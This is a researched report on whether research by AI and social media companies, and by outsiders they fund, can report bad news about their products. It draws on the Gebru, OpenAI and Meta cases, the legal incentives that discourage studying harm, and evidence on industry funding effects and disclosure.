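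| Google's study of requests | Estimated environmental effects | Carbon and water | Only with Google's records | Google |

The weak point of the usage studies is the software that sorts the conversations. If it labels a message about a break-up as a request for writing help, the published totals will be wrong, and readers can't detect the error from the totals alone. Chatterji and colleagues partly addressed this by testing their software on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had agreed to share, and comparing its labels with those of human readers. Other researchers can repeat that test, but they can't tell from it whether the software is as accurate on conversations that people would rather not share.

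The trial is the easiest to repeat because it doesn't depend on company records. A university could recruit another thousand people, add a group that avoids chatbots, and follow everyone for a year. That would be expensive, but the university wouldn't need OpenAI's permission. Mistral's study can't be repeated this way, but its two outside reviewers could at least question the method before publication.

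*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* finds that academics, non-profits and other independent organisations test models for bias and harmful content more broadly and more rigorously than AI developers do. They can do this because anyone with access to a chatbot can send it thousands of questions. But only developers can say with authority where their data came from, what training cost and who moderated the content, and they often don't disclose this information. Outsiders also can't see the studies that a company chose not to publish, and some former employees allege that companies have held back unwelcome findings.

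### The claim that nobody has assessed human rights

In June 2026 the asset manager Amundi told investors that none of 200 major technology companies had shown proof of conducting comprehensive human rights impact assessments of their AI systems. This does not establish that the companies had never examined how AI affects people's rights.

Amundi's *The Social Dimensions of Responsible AI Deployment* (2026) cites the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, which draws on the alliance's ranking of 200 companies. The alliance's summary states that none of the companies disclose the results of their assessments. Its main text states that none showed proof of a comprehensive assessment, and that companies which claimed to do assessments "rarely" disclosed their scope or results. The main text's version, which Amundi repeated accurately, is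 safer because "rarely" allows for some disclosure.

*About the data*, a page on the company information site Wikirate, gives the ranking's criterion for "comprehensive". To pass, a company must disclose that it assesses its AI's effects on human rights, in addition to its general checks. It must describe what each assessment covers, identify the people affected and the risks to their rights, and show that it consults people and monitors effects throughout the system's life. A company that published a thorough study of one product but didn't describe any monitoring afterwards would fail.

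Such partial assessments exist. The alliance says that one Microsoft commissioned, on technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies, comes close to the standard. In 2019 Google published a summary of the consultancy BSR's assessment of a tool for recognising celebrities' faces. Both assessments cover particular tools with obvious risks to privacy and liberty, rather than a general-purpose chatbot.

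The 200 companies include chipmakers, telecoms firms and platforms such as Spotify and Uber, many of which mainly use or supply AI rather than develop it. The result therefore describes the technology industry as a whole and doesn't show how the leading AI developers compare with the other companies.

The ranking measures only what companies disclose, so a company that did a careful assessment and kept it private gets the same result as one that did nothing. The United Nations principles on business and human rights allow companies to keep assessments private, so a company could satisfy them and still fail the ranking's test.

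## Can a company's own ethics and social research staff report bad news?

Company researchers sometimes publish bad news about their employer's products, but usually only with their managers' permission. An employer can withhold a finding it dislikes, ask for changes, or stop the research before it produces results.

An in-house ethics or social research department usually studies how products affect people and advises the engineers who design them. Its staff can see unreleased features, the results of experiments on live users, and the options managers turned down. They could learn within weeks, for example, whether a new memory feature in the teenagers' chatbot kept pupils talking late at night.

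A company controls every stage of its own staff's research. A research manager can refuse to approve a study, a lawyer can ask for different wording, a communications department can delay the paper, and an executive can close the team. Outsiders may notice when a team closes, but they rarely hear about a rejected study.

### Disputes at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known dispute involves Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she co-wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from text on the internet. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked to know who had reviewed the paper, among other conditions, and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google said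 it accepted her resignation and ended her employment immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper a day before their deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. Dean's objections were reasons to delay or revise the paper, but removing the employees' names would have addressed neither objection, though it would have protected Google's reputation.

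The paper came out in March 2021. By then Google had also fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Later that year, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to study AI without working for a company that sells it.

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had cut the team from about 30 people to seven the previous October, then laid off the rest as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which sets its rules, and that more people across the company were now doing such work. Both accounts may be true, since a company can hire more people to apply its rules while losing those best placed to question a design.

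OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI moved his staff to other teams. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Brundage complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he didn't work in the industry.

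Brundage seems to have left OpenAI on good terms. The company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, but he worried that accepting them might compromise his independence, or appear to. In January 2026 he launched a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

Brundage's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Tom Cunningham, a member of the economics team, worked with Chatterji on *How People Use ChatGPT* and left in September 2025, the month the paper came out. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), citing WIRED, reports that at least one other member of the team had also left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that the company had become more cautious about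 publishing on job losses and preferred positive findings.

OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects, but that people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes because it puts AI into the world. Kwon's reasoning could lead OpenAI to publish problems together with plans to fix them, but it could also be used to justify withholding every problem that has no easy fix.

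The allegation is plausible but unproven, because the published reports don't identify any paper that OpenAI blocked. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter, since a larger team can still publish findings selectively. Another reason for concern is that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a specialist in damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Cunningham now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

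### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's researchers have published some unwelcome findings. Wilmers and colleagues reported in 2026 that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hires. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers also reported on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Conversations that seriously risked distorting a user's judgement were rare, but users tended to rate the riskier ones more highly. In March, Anthropic brought together its societal impacts and economics researchers and its testers of dangerous capabilities in the new Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark.

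Mrinank Sharma, lead author of the January study, left Anthropic the following month. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for himself and the organisation to let values govern actions. He didn't say that anyone had blocked his research.

Others think Anthropic is too keen to publish bad news. eWeek quotes David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, who accused the company of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that suited it. Sacks opposed the rules Anthropic wanted, so he was not neutral. But he had a point about incentives, because warnings about AI in general may help a company that presents itself as the careful one. It would take more independence to publish a finding that Claude harms its users more than rival products do. Clark may be able to protect the institute from other executives, but as a co-founder he also has a large financial interest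 in the company.

These cases don't show how often companies suppress research. Most became public because someone resigned or lost a job. Researchers whose papers passed review without trouble have little reason to contact a journalist, and those who quietly dropped a study and stayed are unlikely to talk about it.

### When research becomes evidence

Meta's experience shows why managers might fear research by their own staff. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected their users. In October 2023, 42 attorneys general sued the company. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General said Meta had assured the public its features were safe for young people "despite its own internal research showing they’re not".

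Meta lost two jury trials in March 2026.

- In New Mexico, a jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of its platforms, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August a judge added $567 million for protecting young users, as Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports.
- In Los Angeles, a jury awarded a young woman $6 million from Meta and Google. It found that their platforms were defectively designed and that the companies had failed to warn of the danger, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

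On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 51 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $12 billion is guaranteed and that most of the rest depends on rivals accepting similar limits on teenagers' use. The states had relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, according to a statement by EPIC, an American privacy group (*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

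Publishing research on harm can give an AI company some legal protection, even though these cases could persuade a manager that it is safer not to study harm. The New Mexico jury punished Meta for what it had told the public, and a company that had published its findings would have been much harder to accuse of hiding them. Publication gives less protection against claims like those in Los Angeles, because a plaintiff can use a published study to argue that a design was defective.

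### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

The most detailed evidence of legal pressure on researchers comes from messages between Meta employees, dated November 2022 to July 2023. Meta handed them over in the District of Columbia's lawsuit, then tried to take them back by claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. The privilege doesn't cover advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct.

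Judge Yvonne Williams applied the exception in October 2025. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four documents:

- In two of them, researchers relayed advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable because of their stage of development. The stated reason was that government investigators could use the passages.
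- Another concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk from lawsuits.
- The last concerned legal advice on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

Williams found only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Meta had sought and followed the advice to obscure its liability. She said explicitly that she was not deciding whether it had done so. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta called the messages routine discussions with lawyers and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

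*No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that by mid-January 2026 a federal court in California had reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. In two of the documents, lawyers proposed a change to a study called MYST, but it was never made. The presentation did change after lawyers suggested edits, but Meta had kept the earlier versions. The court ordered Meta to hand over the versions from before and after the advice so that the plaintiffs could compare them, but it kept the advice itself confidential.

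A state court in Los Angeles also sided with Meta. It held that lawyers' advice on what future research to do, how to describe it and whether to publish it stays confidential, provided that nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) cited both Californian rulings in asking the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's order. The appeal court refused in July, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reports that it held only that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error", which is a weaker finding than that she was right.

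The Chamber argues that lawyers have good reasons to review research. They may notice that a slide presents one employee's guess as the company's conclusion, or that a researcher has written "this is negligence", which is a legal opinion. One way to judge an edit is by whether it makes the document more accurate. Changing "causes depression" to "is associated with depression" may well improve accuracy, but deleting a correct statement about teenagers' vulnerability does not.

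The Californian rulings also show that the law on destroying evidence does little to protect research. If a lawyer persuades a company to drop a study before it begins, there are no findings to destroy. Meta's statement could be true even if its lawyers had prevented the most important studies.

### When ignorance is cheaper

A simple calculation shows how the law can discourage a company from looking for harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a chatbot feature harms teenagers. (All the figures here are invented.)

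If the company never studies the feature, any harm continues for years and the possible damages reach $1 billion. Without internal evidence, the plaintiffs have a 10% chance of winning. The expected cost to the company is

0.2 × 0.1 × $1,000 million = $20 million.

If the company spends $2 million on a study and finds harm, it removes the feature and loses $50 million in revenue. The possible damages fall to $500 million because the harm ends sooner, but the study raises the plaintiffs' chance of winning to 40%. The expected cost is

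$2 million + 0.2 × ($50 million + 0.4 × $500 million) = $52 million.

The company saves $32 million by not looking, even though a study could have halved the harm. Changing the legal rules changes the result.

| Rule | Expected cost without a study | Expected cost with a study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $20 million | $52 million |
| Plaintiffs can't use the study if the company acts on it | $20 million | $22 million |
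| Failing to look counts as heavily as a damaging study | $80 million | $52 million |
| Both changes | $80 million | $22 million |

Good outside evidence of harm also makes it more expensive for a company to skip the study, because plaintiffs become more likely to win without internal documents. Under the starting assumptions, doing the study becomes the cheaper choice once that likelihood exceeds 26%.

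The calculation leaves out a company's other reasons to study its products, such as keeping customers and defending itself in court. Amy Mushahwar, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*, thinks the verdicts will make companies, including AI companies, examine their products more closely, since they need measurements to prove that their safety policies work. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* reports a concern that some firms may cut back sensitive research instead. Companies could do both by measuring how well their safeguards work but not studying whether the product makes people lonelier.

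### Three ways to change the incentive

One remedy is to protect good-faith research from use in court. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American hospitals similar protection. It makes the analyses of medical errors they prepare for approved safety organisations confidential, but does not extend that protection to patients' original records. An AI law could likewise protect a company's analysis and leave the underlying usage data available to plaintiffs.

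If the law broadly protected internal research, a company could label every embarrassing document as research. The states would have lost much of their evidence against Meta under such a rule. It would be safer to protect only studies that the company publishes promptly and acts on.

Another remedy is to require AI companies to study their products' social effects. Since 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to order drug companies to investigate signs of serious risk after a medicine goes on sale. A similar rule would stop AI companies from choosing not to investigate, but a reluctant company could comply with a study too small to find anything. A regulator would therefore have to approve the question, the size of the study and the deadline.

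The third remedy is liability for wilful ignorance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court said that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly likely to exist and deliberately avoids learning of it. A company that cancels a study after seeing worrying early results might meet that test, but one that never hired researchers might not, because it never formed the belief. Negligence law reaches further because it also covers what a careful company should have known, but plaintiffs still have to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

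Requiring companies to study the most serious risks, while protecting the studies they publish, looks better than any of these remedies alone. Companies could not avoid studying those risks, and they would risk less by reporting the results honestly.

### Safeguards inside the company

Companies could also give their researchers more independence without waiting for a new law.

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | What could still happen |
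|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed right to publish | Managers block a finished paper | Managers refuse to approve the study |
| Reporting line to the board | Communications staff control the research | The board shares the executives' interests |
| Protected budget | Executives close the team after bad news | Managers withhold data or redirect the work |
| Whistleblower protection | The company punishes someone who reveals findings | Nobody does the research in the first place |

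The right to publish would have helped Gebru most. The company could have a fixed period, such as 60 days, to remove personal data, trade secrets and details of unfixed security flaws. It would put any other objection in a published reply. To prevent the kind of pressure described in the Meta documents, researchers would also need the right to begin some studies without managers' approval, and a public register of those studies so that outsiders would notice if one disappeared.

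Reporting to the board would remove the conflict in OpenAI's arrangement, where the chief economist answered to the head of global affairs. But directors can face pressure too. Meyer recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Researchers would be safer reporting to directors whom the chief executive could not easily remove.

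Microsoft's team might have benefited more from a budget fixed for several years. But an in-house team also depends on other departments for data and engineers, so the budget would have to come with guaranteed access to both.

Whistleblower protection matters most when other safeguards fail. In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies called for it in an open letter (Knight, 2024, *OpenAI Employees Warn of a Culture of Risk and Retaliation*). Until that year, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public. New laws would need to protect staff who report legal harms as well as lawbreaking, since a company's chatbot can make teenagers lonelier without the company breaking any law.

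Under Meta's settlement, an independent auditor will monitor the company for five years, with access to its staff, raw data and internal documents. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding and that the full reports will apparently be confidential, although JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) mentions public summaries. The auditor also has no access to privileged material, so it might never see a lawyer's advice to researchers to drop a study.

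## Does company money bias outside research?

Company money probably biases outside research, even when every researcher is honest. The strongest evidence comes from medicine. Studies of AI and social media research have found many ties to companies but have rarely tested whether those ties change the results.

The funding effect is the tendency of industry-funded research to favour that industry, through its results or its choice of questions. A company can decide whether to give a university psychologist money and data, and whom to approach for the next study, even though it can't fire her or rewrite her paper as it could with its own staff.

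### How honest studies can mislead

A company can pay for research into other causes of a problem. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded a great deal of work on the link between inactivity and obesity. That link is real, but studying it reveals little about sugary drinks. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial distraction". They add that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or helped with research on warning labels and other ways to discourage users from sharing false news. This work may be useful, but it treats users' behaviour as the problem rather than the platform's design. An AI company could similarly pay for studies of why lonely teenagers turn to chatbots, but not of the features that keep them talking.

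A company can also choose which findings to publicise. Suppose a chatbot harms teenagers and 20 teams study it, each with an 80% chance of detecting the harm. About four teams will miss it. If the company promotes only those teams' studies, it can mislead the public even if everything it says about them is true.

Researchers can depend on a company for data even if they take none of its money. Academics in a Meta programme called Social Science One waited almost two years for data. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing suggests that Meta did this deliberately, but outsiders had no other data to check against. *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science* (Matias, Waldrip and Lazer, 2026) examined studies of online platforms in three general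 science journals. Of these studies, 34% relied on special arrangements with companies, and other researchers could repeat only 26% today.

The terms of access can also prevent researchers from finding something the company would not welcome. In a later project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenage users but not the content those teenagers saw. Without that content, the laboratories can't test for the kind of harm suggested by Meta's own research, which had found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, against 3.3% for other teenagers.

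Self-censorship is the hardest of these influences to detect, because a study that nobody proposes leaves no record. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Anyone else at the university who relied on tobacco money could see, without being warned, that they might lose it if they acted against the industry's interests.

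Researchers also have to choose a method, and reasonable methods can give different answers. When Meta and a group of academics studied the 2020 US election, they found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using Facebook. That result met the usual standard of statistical significance, but failed the stricter one the researchers applied because they had tested many outcomes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that it would have passed the looser standard Meta used in research on Facebook's benefits for well-being. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and two examples don't establish a pattern. But a company that was routinely lenient about benefits and strict about harms could make its product look better without breaking any rule.

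### Industrial selection

A company can bias research without influencing any researcher's choice of method, by funding people who already use the method it prefers. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how this happened with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats.

Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Some, including Joel Morganroth, checked whether a patient's heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks. A group at Harvard checked whether patients lived longer, which took years and cost far more. Drug companies funded the quicker method. The researchers who used it published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard even among cardiologists who had no company funding. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs increased the risk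 of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed at least tens of thousands of people.

Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him, and several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Winkle, another early enthusiast, changed his mind after noticing potentially deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

The same could happen with chatbots. Imagine 20 psychologists who study how a chatbot affects teenagers and can each afford two studies in a career. (All the figures are invented.) Five measure mood straight after a chat and find that it improves. The other 15 follow teenagers for a year and find that regular users do slightly worse. Ten of the 40 studies, or 25%, favour the chatbot.

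The company now pays for four extra studies by each psychologist who measures mood. Those five people produce 30 studies, as many as the other 15 put together, so the favourable share becomes

30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50%.

Nobody has changed a method or a result. The shift toward measuring mood grows in the next generation if students learn their methods from established researchers and the most productive researchers train the most students. The psychologists who measure mood now produce half the studies, so they train half of the new researchers, whom the company also funds.

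| | Psychologists who measure mood | Their studies | Other studies | Share favouring the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 5 of 20 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| First funded generation | 5 of 20 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Second funded generation | 10 of 20 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Third funded generation | 15 of 20 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Holman and Bruner simulated a more elaborate version on a computer. Twenty researchers compare two treatments that work 50% and 45% of the time on average, but each researcher's method makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favors the inferior treatment by more than a set margin. The researchers consider only the evidence and ignore who funds them. Even so, modest funding made the group considerably less likely to settle on the better treatment.

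In the simulation, funding made no difference when all the researchers used the same method, because the company had no reason to favor one over another. When their methods varied, the researchers sometimes settled on the worse treatment even without company money. The simulation shows that industrial selection can mislead honest researchers, but it can't show how often that happens.

Public money can make the problem worse. Suppose a government agency can pay for 20 more studies in the first funded generation. If it funds the most productive psychologists, all 20 studies go to those who measure mood, and the favourable share rises from 50% to 63%. If the agency ignores the studies that the company paid for, all the psychologists look equally productive, so each gets one more study and the share falls to 44%. Holman and Bruner's simulation produced the same contrast. In practice, public funders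 commonly favour applicants who already have industry support, according to *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022).

### Tobacco, drugs and medical devices

The tobacco industry is the best-known case of deliberate influence. In 1986 its Council for Tobacco Research boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research that led to nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla report that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous, and looked for other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

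Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is a better guide to how much ordinary sponsorship matters than the conduct of tobacco companies, which were hiding what they knew. The 2017 review covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Its main measure is the risk ratio, the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature.

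| Feature | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the evidence for this ratio as moderate-quality and the evidence on conclusions as low-quality. It describes the results on harms as "similar", but the interval is so wide that sponsored studies could be much more or much less likely to favour the product.

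The sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The difference in results must therefore come from something those checks miss. Companies might compare their drug with a weak rival, for example, or leave disappointing studies unpublished. A more innocent possibility is that companies pay to test the products they have most reason to think will work. Cochrane concluded that the pattern was an industry bias, but nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, so innocent reasons may explain part of it.

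We can't assume the 1.27 figure from drug research applies to AI. Drug companies usually have to register their trials and satisfy a regulator, whereas researchers studying chatbots and loneliness may not have to do either. But a drug trial can decide whether a product goes on sale, and few chatbot studies matter that much to an AI company.

### AI ethics professors

The much-quoted figure that 58% of AI ethics faculty had received money from large technology companies comes from a paper by Abdalla and Abdalla that first circulated in 2020. They examined the public records of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of these, 49 had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or social effects since 2015. They could establish whether 33 of the 49 had received company funding, and 19 of those 33 (58%) had at some point won a grant or award from a company such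 as Google, Microsoft or IBM.

If none of the remaining 16 had received such money, the true share would be 39%, and if all of them had, it would be 71%. Four elite universities also can't represent the whole field. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have taken company money than AI professors in general, whose share was also 58%.

Counting PhD funding and past jobs as well raised the share among the ethics group to 97%. That figure is less reliable because an incomplete CV can show a tie but can't rule one out. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that the money shapes research, often without anyone intending it, but they didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors.

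### Social media research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) made a larger and more careful count for social media research in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, looking for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them or collaborated with their staff. They counted only ties recent enough to fall within each journal's disclosure period, which ranges from three to five years.

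- They found such ties, which they call "disclosable", in 49% of the articles. A reader could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20%.
- Authors of 227 articles declared that they had no competing interests. The researchers found ties in 42% of these.
- Of 80 academics who had edited the articles, 34% had a tie. Editors with recent ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles mentioned this.
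- Most authors had no ties at all. A tenth of them accounted for 79% of all the years of company support.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This figure is less certain than the others because reviewers are usually anonymous, and the estimate assumes that the anonymous ones resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

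The evidence closest to showing a funding effect is a difference between topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from a platform's design. Ties were about as common in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks as in the articles overall.

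The study counts researchers' ties to companies and doesn't show that any result was wrong. Collaboration was the most common tie, so a paper written with a Microsoft employee could count the same as a large grant from Meta. Companies may have drawn researchers towards misinformation, or they may have picked people who already studied it. Misinformation researchers may also have needed a platform's help with experiments more than other researchers did.

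In one respect, the count is probably too low. The researchers could compare public records with CVs for editors, and the public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors weren't neutral, since they had argued in 2025 that industry was already manipulating research in this field. They did declare their own links to companies, including hotel stays paid for by Google and Meta.

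### Research on AI itself

The recent studies of AI research also measure company ties rather than bias. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. About 28% had at least one author from a company, and by 2024 more than a third did. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies had funded 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022. The company-funded papers were three times as likely to become highly cited as papers with public or non-profit funding, and they tended to cite one another.

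The percentages in these studies differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | What they examined | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 33 professors who had written on AI ethics | A grant or award at any time | 58% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 articles on social media | Recent funding, employment or collaboration | 49% |
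| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 papers on language AI | An author who works for a company | 28% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI conference papers from 2018 to 2022 | Funding that the authors acknowledge | 10% |

None of these studies compares the findings of company-funded and independent AI research, as Cochrane did for drugs. Most of the papers that Gnewuch and Ruas or Bosten and Kleinberg counted are also technical. A company that pays for research on a faster translation program has less reason to want a particular answer than one that pays for a study of whether its chatbot makes people lonely.

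Research on AI and programmers' productivity is closer to that second case. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, funded several of the best-known experiments on it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of the field, calls the experiments rigorous but relies on independently funded work where possible. It also reports that about 53% of studies in the field concern Copilot. That may only reflect Copilot's popularity, but it leaves less evidence about rival tools.

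AI researchers can depend on companies without taking their money. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues examined 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference and found that 87 used an existing trained model. Companies had produced nearly all such models. Aitken and colleagues say this dependence doesn't prove that companies have captured the field.

### The case for accepting company money

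The best argument for working with companies is that some questions can't be answered any other way. Only OpenAI can change ChatGPT for half its users and see what happens. In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, 72% of the AI researchers surveyed named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work. Even Bak-Coleman and his co-authors oppose a complete separation. In their 2025 paper, they accept that collaboration gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get and helps them turn their findings into better products.

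Companies also have far more money. Aitken and colleagues report that in 2021 Google spent more on its AI subsidiary DeepMind than the US government spent on all non-military AI. Public support for research on social effects may be shrinking. University at Buffalo's *Researchers say funding is critical to understanding the effects of social media* (2025) warns that changes in federal policy could limit that support, and the Coalition for Independent Technology Research describes targeted government cuts and nervous charities. The coalition represents researchers who refuse money from large technology companies and is itself raising funds, so it has an interest in publicizing the shortage. If it is right, though, many researchers who turn down company money will have no funding.

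The coalition's report also suggests that not all other funding is neutral. It criticizes funders close to Silicon Valley for favoring work on speculative, long-term dangers over work on present harms such as job losses and biased decisions. Companies make similar complaints about their critics. Google once questioned a campaign group's work because Oracle, a Google rival, had funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla cite this as support for their own view.

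Scientists who work with industry often resent being suspected of bias, because they believe they have the same training and standards as everyone else. The idea of industrial selection lets people discuss bias without insulting these scientists, because it assumes they are honest. It also complicates a common argument for company funding. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which academics with industry funding published more than others. This benefits those academics, but extra output from the researchers a company selects is how its preferred method comes to dominate.

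The case for company involvement is strongest when a study needs something only the company has. It is weaker for work a university could do alone if someone else paid, such as the ChatGPT trial on loneliness. A company can also share data with researchers it doesn't fund.

### What disclosure can repair

Disclosure lets readers examine company-funded and independent studies separately, and it helps editors find reviewers without ties. It also takes little effort. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the main association for research on language AI doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and suggest adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission form.

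Rules alone don't ensure that people disclose their ties to companies. Medicine has worried about this problem for decades, yet Mesa's *Most Medical Papers Didn’t Disclose Industry Payments* reports on an analysis of 62 clinical trials published in two leading medical journals in 2017. The analysis found that 81% of authors had failed to disclose payments from industry. In AI, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that an article about AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom hadn't disclosed their company affiliations, including a vice president at Meta.

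Bak-Coleman has called on journals to audit the social media research they have published and correct the record where an undisclosed tie broke their rules, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). He leaves open the possibility that some of the ties he found broke no rule. Authors may not have thought of a past collaboration as a conflict, and clearer disclosure forms would help.

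Even perfect disclosure of funding cannot undo industrial selection once it has changed who works in the field. In the first funded generation of the chatbot example, a reader could discard the 20 studies that the company paid for, and the favourable share would return to 25%. In the third generation, 75% of the remaining studies would favour the chatbot even after the reader discarded all 60 company-funded ones, because the researchers now in the field use the same method when someone else pays.

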